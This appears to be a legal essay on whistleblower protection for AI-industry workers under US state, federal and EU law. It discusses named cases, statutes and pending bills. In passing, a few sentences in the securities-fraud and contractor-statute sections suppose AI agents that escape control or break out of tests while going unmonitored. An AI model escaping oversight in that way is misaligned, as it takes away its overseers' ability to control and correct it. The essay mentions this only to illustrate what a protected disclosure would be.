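Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, until the company dismissed him in September 2025. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The suit alleges that the company fired him days after he warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots could "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).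 It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee.

Like Kim, Gruendel relies on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 and on public policy. His facts fit the doctrine better, mainly because the people in danger included his colleagues. California has long required employers to provide a safe workplace, and in *Hentzel v. Singer* (1982) an appeal court allowed a suit by an employee who said the company had fired him for complaining about colleagues' tobacco smoke. Gruendel can also point to a specific machine, measured forces and a near miss, whereas Kim's warnings about weapons depend on what unknown users might do with Grok's answers.

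Warnings about danger to future customers are a little harder to tie to a public policy, because workplace safety law does not protect people at home. Gruendel has a separate argument about investors. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he had presented a safety plan to two investors who later funded the company, and he objected that Figure drastically changed the plan in the month the funding round closed, which "could be interpreted as fraud". Laws against defrauding investors are old and plainly serve the public.

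A Figure spokesperson said that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a vague "change in business direction". If he can prove that, a jury may wonder why the explanation changed. Kim's equivalent evidence is Hendrycks's account of what Ba said. Kim also has the advantage of having reported in writing to his company's lawyers.

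### Resigning in protest

Someone who resigns has no wrongful dismissal claim unless the law treats the resignation as a dismissal, which is called constructive dismissal. Under the California test from *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the employer must have deliberately created, or knowingly allowed, working conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to resign. The employee must also show that the employer's reason violated public policy.

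Turner, who worked for a brewer, had complained about colleagues' alleged lawbreaking and later received a poor performance review. The California Supreme Court held that neither the review nor the mere presence of illegal conduct in the workplace made his job intolerable. It accepted that a single serious event, such as an ultimatum to commit a crime, can be enough. In *Gantt*, the employer demoted the manager soon after he spoke to investigators, and a jury could treat his departure for another job within weeks as a dismissal.

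Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is an example of a protest that was far from meeting that standard. Coxon had trained models at OpenAI since 2023. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, and announced his resignation on X on 8 September. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

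Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Jacob Coxon, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026). Senators as politically different as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded within a day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon testified on 5 October before New York's city council, which was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of fines on AI companies.

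None of this would help Coxon much in court, and nothing in his public account suggests that he wants to sue. He told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would lead to later. He had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but felt that even a safety role would make him complicit. A judge would find no intolerable conditions in his account and no law that Anthropic had broken.

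According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon quit after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. An employee who resigns voluntarily normally cannot recover forfeited shares as damages, whereas Kim can at least argue that xAI took his away.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, came slightly closer to describing a problem at work when he wrote that his team "constantly" faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). That is still far too general to support a claim. A researcher would have a reasonable claim if a manager had told them to sign a misleading risk summary or leave, and a stronger one if they had first refused in writing. Without such an ultimatum, an employee who wants to keep the option of suing is usually better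 off reporting the problem and staying in the job.

### Texas and New York

SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas, where the public policy exception is much narrower. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump a boat's bilge water overboard, which the Coast Guard had told him was illegal. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue, but limited the exception to employees fired solely for refusing to commit an act that carries criminal penalties. An employee loses if the employer also had a legitimate reason for the dismissal. The same court held in *Safeshred v. Martinez* (2012) that an employee who meets this test can seek punitive damages.

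Texas does not extend this protection to people who report wrongdoing. In *Winters v. Houston Chronicle* (1990), the court rejected the claim of a newspaper employee who said he lost his job for telling managers about inflated circulation figures and kickbacks. Kim would very likely lose in Texas too, because he does not say anyone ordered him to commit a crime. So would a tester dismissed for reporting a missing evaluation. A tester who refused an order to lie to a federal agency about a model could win, since such a lie is usually a crime, but would have to prove the refusal was the only reason for the dismissal.

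New York's courts have declined to create a general public policy claim. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), an accountant alleged that his company fired him for reporting $50 million in improper accounting, and the state's highest court left such protection to the legislature. It made an exception in *Wieder v. Skala* (1992) for a lawyer who insisted that his firm report a colleague's misconduct, because professional rules required the report and the firm's whole business depended on those rules. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), it refused to extend the exception to a hedge fund's compliance officer who said he was fired after confronting the chief executive about suspicious trades. An AI safety researcher resembles the compliance officer more than the lawyer, so in New York would have to rely on the state's whistleblower statute.

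## Federal whistleblower claims in the United States

If a developer in Texas fires a tester for reporting a missing evaluation, the tester will probably get no help from state law and will need a federal claim. Federal statutes protect people who report fraud on investors, fraud on the government, and certain dangers and abuses at federal contractors. None protects warnings about AI safety as such, so a safety warning is protected only if it also reports one of these problems. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect AI warnings directly, was still pending in November 2026.

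| Law | Employers | What the employee reports | Where a claim starts | Back pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Public companies and their consolidated subsidiaries | Fraud, or a breach of a securities rule | Labor Department | Single |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Public or private | A possible breach of securities law, reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Federal court | Double |
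| Contractor statutes | Federal contractors and grantees | A serious danger to the public, or wrongdoing involving a federal contract or grant | The agency's inspector general | Single |
| False Claims Act | Public or private | Fraud on the federal government | Federal court | Double |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Public or private | An AI security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a neglected danger | Labor Department | Double |

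### Sarbanes-Oxley and lies to investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 806 applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. (It can also protect employees of a public company's contractors, under *Lawson v. FMR*.)

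The employee must reasonably believe that someone has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, broken an SEC rule, or broken another federal law against defrauding shareholders. The report can go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

Danger is not on the list of violations that employees are protected for reporting, and courts will not always infer fraud from it. In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a manager at an engineering company said he lost his job for complaining that a colleague was approving fire-safety designs without proper review. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that an employee need not prove every element of fraud, but held that he could not reasonably have believed the company was defrauding its shareholders because the careless reviews were too remotely connected to investors. A tester at an AI developer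 who reports only a missing evaluation is in much the same position.

The tester has a stronger case if the company has told investors something the tester knows is false. Under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement about a material fact, made knowingly or recklessly, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts following *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) weigh both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be, so even a small chance of a disaster that would ruin the company can be material.

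A company's public statements about safety can lead to a securities case, as Boeing's did. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew one of the plane's flight control systems posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

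A general assurance such as "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to count as fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence violates the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Companies can mislead investors in this way by describing a problem they already have as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over allegations that it discovered a flaw exposing users' private data and then told investors its risks had not materially changed. By the same logic, a developer might commit fraud by warning investors that its AI agents could one day escape control when they already had.

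A tester at a public company should therefore report the false statement as well as the missing test. "We released this model untested" is a weak disclosure under section 806, but it becomes much stronger if the tester adds that the company's annual report says it tests every model before release.

Section 806 may also protect employees who report lies to customers. In *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), an appeals court held that it covers reports of mail or wire fraud even if shareholders are not the target. An employee could use that reasoning to claim protection for reporting falsified test results that helped sell a model to a hospital, though not every court has read the section so broadly.

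Before going to court, an employee with a section 806 claim must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not issued a final decision 180 days after the complaint, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, they can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for litigation costs and other losses.

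*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made these claims easier to prove. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. UBS fired him after he complained to his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant the reports. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that they must find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an employee has to show that the complaint contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer felt any hostility. The employer then has the same defence, with the same high standard of proof, as under California's section 1102.6.

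This should help safety staff, whose managers may like them personally but want to stop their reports from delaying a launch. It has not yet helped Murray much, because in 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial over a different jury instruction. The trial judge had told jurors it was enough for the report to have "tended to affect" the decision, and the appeals court considered that standard too weak.

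### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft in the United States have long been able to use section 806. Courts have mostly refused to apply it to people who work abroad, so a researcher in Google DeepMind's London office probably could not use it.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. Section 806 should now cover xAI's employees too, as long as SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts. The listing came too late for Devin Kim, whom xAI had dismissed nine months earlier. Even now, an employee who repeated Kim's warning that Grok could help people make weapons would need more than the warning itself, such as evidence that SpaceX had misled investors about how it prevents this.

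Anthropic had not yet gone public when it amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026. Filing a registration statement does not bring a company under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because the duty to file regular reports begins only when the registration takes effect. Some other parts of the act apply earlier because they cover any "issuer", which the act defines to include a company whose registration is pending, but section 806 does not use that term. An Anthropic employee who challenged a claim in the draft prospectus and lost their job before the registration took effect would therefore probably have no claim under section 806. This gap is unfortunate because a company preparing to list is making some of its most important statements to investors.

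(A private company must also register its shares once it has enough shareholders, generally 2,000. Shares that employees received as pay mostly do not count, which helps large developers stay below the limit.)

### Why Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to federal court, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has given the SEC information about a violation. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said the company fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC.

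Under the SEC's rules, the employee must report to the SEC in writing before the retaliation happens. A tester who warns a manager, is fired and then writes to the SEC has reported too late.

Dodd-Frank has an advantage for staff at private developers because its ban on retaliation is not limited to public companies. The rules against securities fraud also apply to private share sales, so a developer that raises money by exaggerating its safeguards can commit securities fraud years before it goes public. Robert Gruendel says Figure AI abandoned a safety plan that he had presented to investors. He would have had a plausible Dodd-Frank claim if he had written to the SEC before the company dismissed him.

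A person whose original tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can also receive an SEC award of 10–30% of the money collected.

### Working for a federal contractor

Two statutes protect employees of companies that do business with the federal government. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers most civilian agencies, and section 4701 of title 10 covers the Defense Department and NASA (National Law Review, *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*, 2026). These statutes come closer than any other existing federal law to protecting a pure safety warning, because they cover information that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

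The statutes tie most of the other grounds, such as mismanagement or a breach of law, to a federal contract or grant, but they attach no such condition to danger. Read literally, they protect a contractor's employee who warns about a model that the government has never bought. A developer could argue that Congress was concerned only with work done for the government. The wording favors the employee, but a report about a model that an agency uses would avoid the dispute.

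Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees, so older decisions help explain it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, told the Washington Post that thin patrols had led to more accidents on a parkway. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and ruled that the law protected her disclosure. A danger that would arise only under "speculative or improbable" conditions does not qualify.

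These factors favour some AI warnings over others. A prediction that some future system will kill everyone could fail because it doesn't identify a specific, near-term danger, despite the size of the harm. A report that nobody is monitoring agents that have already broken out of one test is far more likely to succeed.

The employer must also be a contractor, subcontractor or grantee. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded up to $200 million to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary of OpenAI, through an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement outside the normal procurement rules. OpenAI could argue that its safety researchers work for a different company, and that the agreement is not the kind of contract the statute covers. I expect a court would look at whether the researchers' own employer had any other federal contracts or subcontracts before deciding those points.

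Acceptable recipients of protected disclosures include members of Congress, inspectors general, the agency officials who oversee the contract, and managers or other employees responsible for investigating misconduct. Outside safety groups do not qualify, so the messages that two of OpenAI's dismissed researchers exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt would not be protected. The two colleagues who reportedly warned executives about unmonitored models would have a better case if OpenAI had punished them. The statutes also exclude the intelligence agencies, so they might not cover a developer's most sensitive government work.

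The employee complains first to the agency's inspector general and can sue if the agency refuses relief or takes more than 210 days. Dupont (2026) reports in *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says* that a defense contractor's former employee won $1.2 million in October, partly under the defense statute.

Congress may soon widen both statutes. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' employees from reprisals ordered by federal officials (Congressional Record, 2026). The House unanimously passed its own version in July, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026), and Newsroom America lists the Senate bill among the House's business for 30 November. The change would matter, for example, if an agency told a developer to get rid of an employee who kept questioning a military project.

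An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their government work. National Law Review points out that the order leaves the whistleblower statutes unchanged. The order could still leave some managers unsure how to treat an employee who has spoken to Congress.

### Suing in the government's name

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of any money recovered. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit and the person who brings it a relator. These suits are the main exception to the rule that an uninjured person cannot sue. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a relator has standing to sue because the act assigns them part of the government's claim.

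Any person can be a relator, including a current or former employee, a contractor, an auditor or a competitor. The relator files the complaint under seal and gives the government the evidence. The government then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A relator cannot bring a claim that someone else has already filed. If the facts are already public, the relator generally needs independent knowledge that adds something material.

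The False Claims Act covers false claims for payment, so unsafe conduct alone does not violate it. A developer might make a false claim by falsely certifying that it had completed security tests required by a contract, by billing an agency for monitoring it never did, or by hiding a failed evaluation that the contract required it to report. The developer must have known that the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

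The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after unlicensed and poorly supervised staff treated her at a mental health clinic. The Supreme Court held that a company can defraud the government by billing for a service while concealing that it broke an important requirement. But if an agency keeps paying when it knows about the breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A developer could use this defence if officials knew about the skipped test and kept using the model.

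The closest precedent for a claim by an AI security engineer is probably the lawsuit by Brian Markus, who ran cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. He alleged that the company had misled the Defense Department and NASA about its compliance with their security rules. The government declined to take over the case, and Markus pursued it himself. Aerojet settled in 2022 for $9 million without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29%. An engineer who knows that an AI developer has misdescribed its protection of model weights under a government contract could bring a similar case.

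The relator normally gets 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes over a suit and 25–30% if it does not, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025). These amounts can be large because the act makes defendants pay three times the government's loss. If an agency paid $20 million for a model that the developer falsely certified as tested, and a court treated the whole price as the loss, the developer would owe $60 million plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator would receive $9–15 million of the $60 million if the government took over the suit, or $15–18 million if it did not. In practice the loss may be much smaller, because the agency received a working model.

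The act also protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation, whether or not they file a *qui tam* suit. Since 2009 it has covered people who report suspected fraud to a supervisor or refuse to take part in it. The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) describes an early case under the wider wording, *Huang v. UVA*, in which the plaintiff did not have to know the act existed. The plaintiff, a client of the firm, won more than $819,000. The firm recommends combining a retaliation claim under the act with one under the contractor statutes. This makes sense for an AI tester, because the contractor statutes' danger ground might succeed where the fraud theory fails.

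#### The constitutional challenge

Some companies argue that only the government may enforce the government's rights. In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to hold that the *qui tam* provisions are unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and several insurers of exaggerating patients' illnesses to collect more from Medicare, the public health programme for older people. Mizelle dismissed the suit, ruling that a relator exercises the power of a federal officer without a proper appointment.

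The appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator works on a single case and receives a one-off payment only if it succeeds. But the court sent two other arguments back to Mizelle, both based on the president's control of the executive branch. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* notes that at least three Supreme Court justices have expressed concern about *qui tam* suits, and that the issue is before two other appeals courts. One of those cases, which has gone to mediation, involves a judgment of more than $1.6 billion.

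Relators can still sue for now, and the Justice Department received nearly 1,300 *qui tam* complaints in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 980 in 2024. The federal appeals court for California upheld the *qui tam* provisions in *United States ex rel. Kelly v. Boeing* (1993), which makes an early defeat less likely there. Even if the Supreme Court struck them down, the ban on retaliation should survive, because an employee who sues over a dismissal is enforcing their own rights.

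### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R. 3460. Under the bill, whistleblowers would no longer need to present a safety warning as a report of fraud.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer that pays them for their work. They would be covered whether or not they worked on safety, however much computing power the company used, and even if it did not develop AI. For example, a nurse who reported a hospital's dangerous use of AI could qualify. Coverage is less clear for staff of outside evaluators, because the developer does not usually pay them directly.

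The bill covers two kinds of problem:

- An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art when the lapse occurs, so poor protection of an older model's weights might not count.
- An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

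The second definition would protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, without SB 53's high threshold of harm. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to delete the words about failing to respond. They object that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence.

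I think they slightly overstate the burden, since the bill also protects employees who reasonably believe there was a violation. Timing is the more serious problem. An employee who reports a danger within hours of finding it has not given the company a chance to respond, so there may not yet be a failure for the employee to report. The law is meant to encourage early warnings, so it should protect a first warning at least as well as a second.

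Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the current text, an employee who reports a departure from a framework required by SB 53 would also have to show a breach of federal law or a neglected danger. They also want the bill to protect people who refuse an unlawful order or help a colleague make a disclosure.

Under the bill, employees could report to Congress, a regulator or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or someone at the company who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. This last clause is broader than section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, because the colleague need not belong to a defined class and the employee can be mistaken about that colleague's authority. The bill does not protect disclosure to the press. Gitau and colleagues would allow it when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is serious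 and imminent.

#### Enforcement and remedies

An employee would begin a claim by filing a complaint with the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from a whistleblower law for the aviation industry. The burdens of proof would be the same as under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. As under that section, the employee could move to federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days.

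The bill allows up to six years to file a court action in some circumstances. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) compares this favourably with the three years it reports for federal employees. But an employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint. The aviation law the bill borrows from allows only 90 days, so an employee who relied on the six years could miss the earlier deadline and lose the claim.

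An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not specify whether unvested shares count as pay. If a researcher at an AI company lost a year's salary of $400,000 and $1.6 million in shares that would have vested that year, double back pay would be $800,000 without the shares and $4 million with them. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to explicitly count equity as pay.

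They would also create a presumption of retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, protect employees whose visas depend on their jobs, and let judges grant an injunction once there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. The aviation procedure partly meets the last point because the Labor Department can order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, though federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order.

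The most ambitious proposal is a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $200 million, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime. A federal law already punishes retaliation with up to ten years in prison, but it protects only people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence, and individuals cannot prosecute under it.

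Employees could not waive their rights under the bill by contract, and employers could not force them into arbitration first. Gitau and colleagues want to go further and forbid companies from discouraging disclosures, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 already does for reports about securities violations.

#### The case for the bill, and its prospects

Supporters argue mainly that insiders know of dangers the law does not yet address. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, 22 groups said that insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The National Whistleblower Center, one of the signatories, compares AI insiders with nuclear and airline safety workers, who already have their own federal protections.

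*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part in the dismissal. The bill would let her bring a claim without identifying a law that the launch would have broken, provided she could reasonably describe a specific danger that OpenAI was neglecting.

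The bill would matter most outside California and to people in the state whom section 1107.1 does not cover, such as contractors and employees without safety duties. It has no clause overriding state whistleblower laws, so a covered employee in California could probably use both federal and state protections.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reports that the bill was still pending in early November. If it has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress.

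## Whistleblower claims in New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Suppose a frontier developer hires a freelance tester to examine an AI system that controls dosing at water treatment plants. The tester finds that it sometimes overrides the limit on chlorine, which could poison about 20 people in a small town. Selling the system breaks no law. The tester warns the manager in charge of the contract, and the developer cancels it a week later.

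The tester has no whistleblower claim in California but probably has one in New York. In the UK, whether the tester has a claim depends on how independently they work, and in the EU it depends on the country.

### New York's section 740

New York's courts have refused to create a general public policy claim, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers more people and more kinds of warning than California's whistleblower statutes. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022) protects current and former employees. It also protects "natural persons" who work as independent contractors to further the employer's business, unless they are employers themselves. A freelancer who has hired an assistant could therefore lose protection, and one who contracts through a personal company could face a dispute over whether a natural person did the work.

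The report must concern an activity, policy or practice of the employer that the employee reasonably believes either breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, most employees had to prove that the practice actually broke a law, and it also had to pose such a danger. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a nuclear laboratory employee who had reported possible radiation exposure, because a reasonable belief that the law had been broken was not enough.

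Section 740 sets no minimum number of casualties. LawAI says that it covers significant harm to even one person, though the word "public" gives an employer room to disagree. *Villarin v. Rabbi Haskel Lookstein School* (2012) supports LawAI's reading, because an appeal court let a school nurse sue over a dismissal that allegedly followed a report of suspected abuse of one pupil. The danger does have to be to health or safety. In a case published by Leagle, an employee complained that a company was not checking whether job applicants could legally work, and the court found no such danger. (That employee might win today by relying on the breach of law alone.)

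Employees are also protected if they object to a dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. This could cover a tester who refused to sign off on a lawful but dangerous release, whereas California protects a refusal only if the activity would actually have been illegal.

The employee can report to almost any public body, including a court, a police officer or a member of a legislature. Unlike in California, however, they must first make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing.

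On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited people who know of "unsafe and illegal conduct" at AI companies to use her office's confidential portal, according to Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* warns companies that punishing someone for a complaint to her office carries significant legal risk. The risk is smaller if the employee used the portal without first telling the employer and none of the exceptions applies, because section 740 may not protect that disclosure.

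The definition of a supervisor has a gap. It covers anyone with authority to direct the employee's work, and any manager with authority to correct "the violation of the law" at issue. If there is no violation, only the first part clearly applies, and an independent contractor may have nobody who directs their work. A judge would probably not read the statute to deny contractors protection the legislature gave them, but a contractor would still be wise to send the warning to whoever gives them instructions.

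Under New York's section 740, a winning plaintiff can get reinstatement (or future pay in its place), lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. Either side can demand a jury trial. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and unlike California law, the text of section 740 does not require clear and convincing evidence of this. A judge can make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the suit had no basis in law or fact.

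### The RAISE Act's missing whistleblower section

New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It contains no whistleblower protections, although its sponsors originally proposed some.

The first New York State Senate bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have forbidden large developers and their contractors to punish or silence people who reported an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. A person who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary injunction, but could have received a penalty of up to $10,000 only if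 the Attorney General sued for it.

The act no longer contained that section when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The legislature rewrote the act in 2026 and did not restore the section. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also states that nothing in it creates a private right of action.

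The loss is limited because the amended act preserves rights under existing law, and section 740 already protects reports of danger with a much lower threshold. From January, section 740 also protects employees who report suspected breaches of the RAISE Act, such as a failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. On a literal reading, it already protects employees in New York who report breaches of SB 53, since it covers violations of any "state" statute without specifying which state.

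The 2026 rewrite also removed a ban on deployment that mattered more to a would-be safety plaintiff. The version signed in December prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. A report of an extreme danger would therefore usually have been a report of a breach as well. The amended act relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much like SB 53, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

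New York has at least prepared to enforce the duties that remain. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened a portal for developers, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The new office that administers the act must publish a list of large developers that have registered. This will make it easier for their employees to tell whether the act covers their employer than it is for Californians under SB 53.

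### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) required member states to pass laws protecting whistleblowers by December 2021. It covers far more people than the American statutes, but its minimum standard does not protect people who warn only of a danger.

Under the directive, a "reporting person" is someone who reports a breach they learned of through their work. This includes freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former workers and anyone supervised by a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that SB 53 lacks this protection, noting that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects companies that the reporting person owns or works for, which could help a freelancer who trades through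 a company.

The information must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, consumer protection or network security. A breach can include conduct that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. Reasonable suspicions count, as do breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, has extended the EU's whistleblower directive to infringements of the act. Before then, someone reporting an AI problem had to fit it into one of the areas of law the directive already covered. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, appears not to have changed the August 2026 date. But it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and an employee can't easily report an infringement of a duty that doesn't yet apply.

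The postponement matters less for frontier models, because the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. An employee who says a developer is ignoring a serious, large-scale danger from such a model is therefore usually also reporting a suspected breach of these duties. SB 53 gives employees fewer grounds for reporting a breach, because it mostly holds developers to plans they wrote themselves.

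#### Where to report

The directive encourages people to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and they do not fear retaliation, but they can go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

Going public is the last resort, and the directive protects it in only a few situations:

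- The person reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of working.

An engineer who told a newspaper that a developer was about to release a model that could spread beyond anyone's control might meet the second condition. Section 740, like California's statutes, does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press.

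The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets whistleblowers answer follow-up questions. The Commission can investigate and fine a developer, but it cannot reinstate a dismissed whistleblower or award compensation.

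#### Suing under national law

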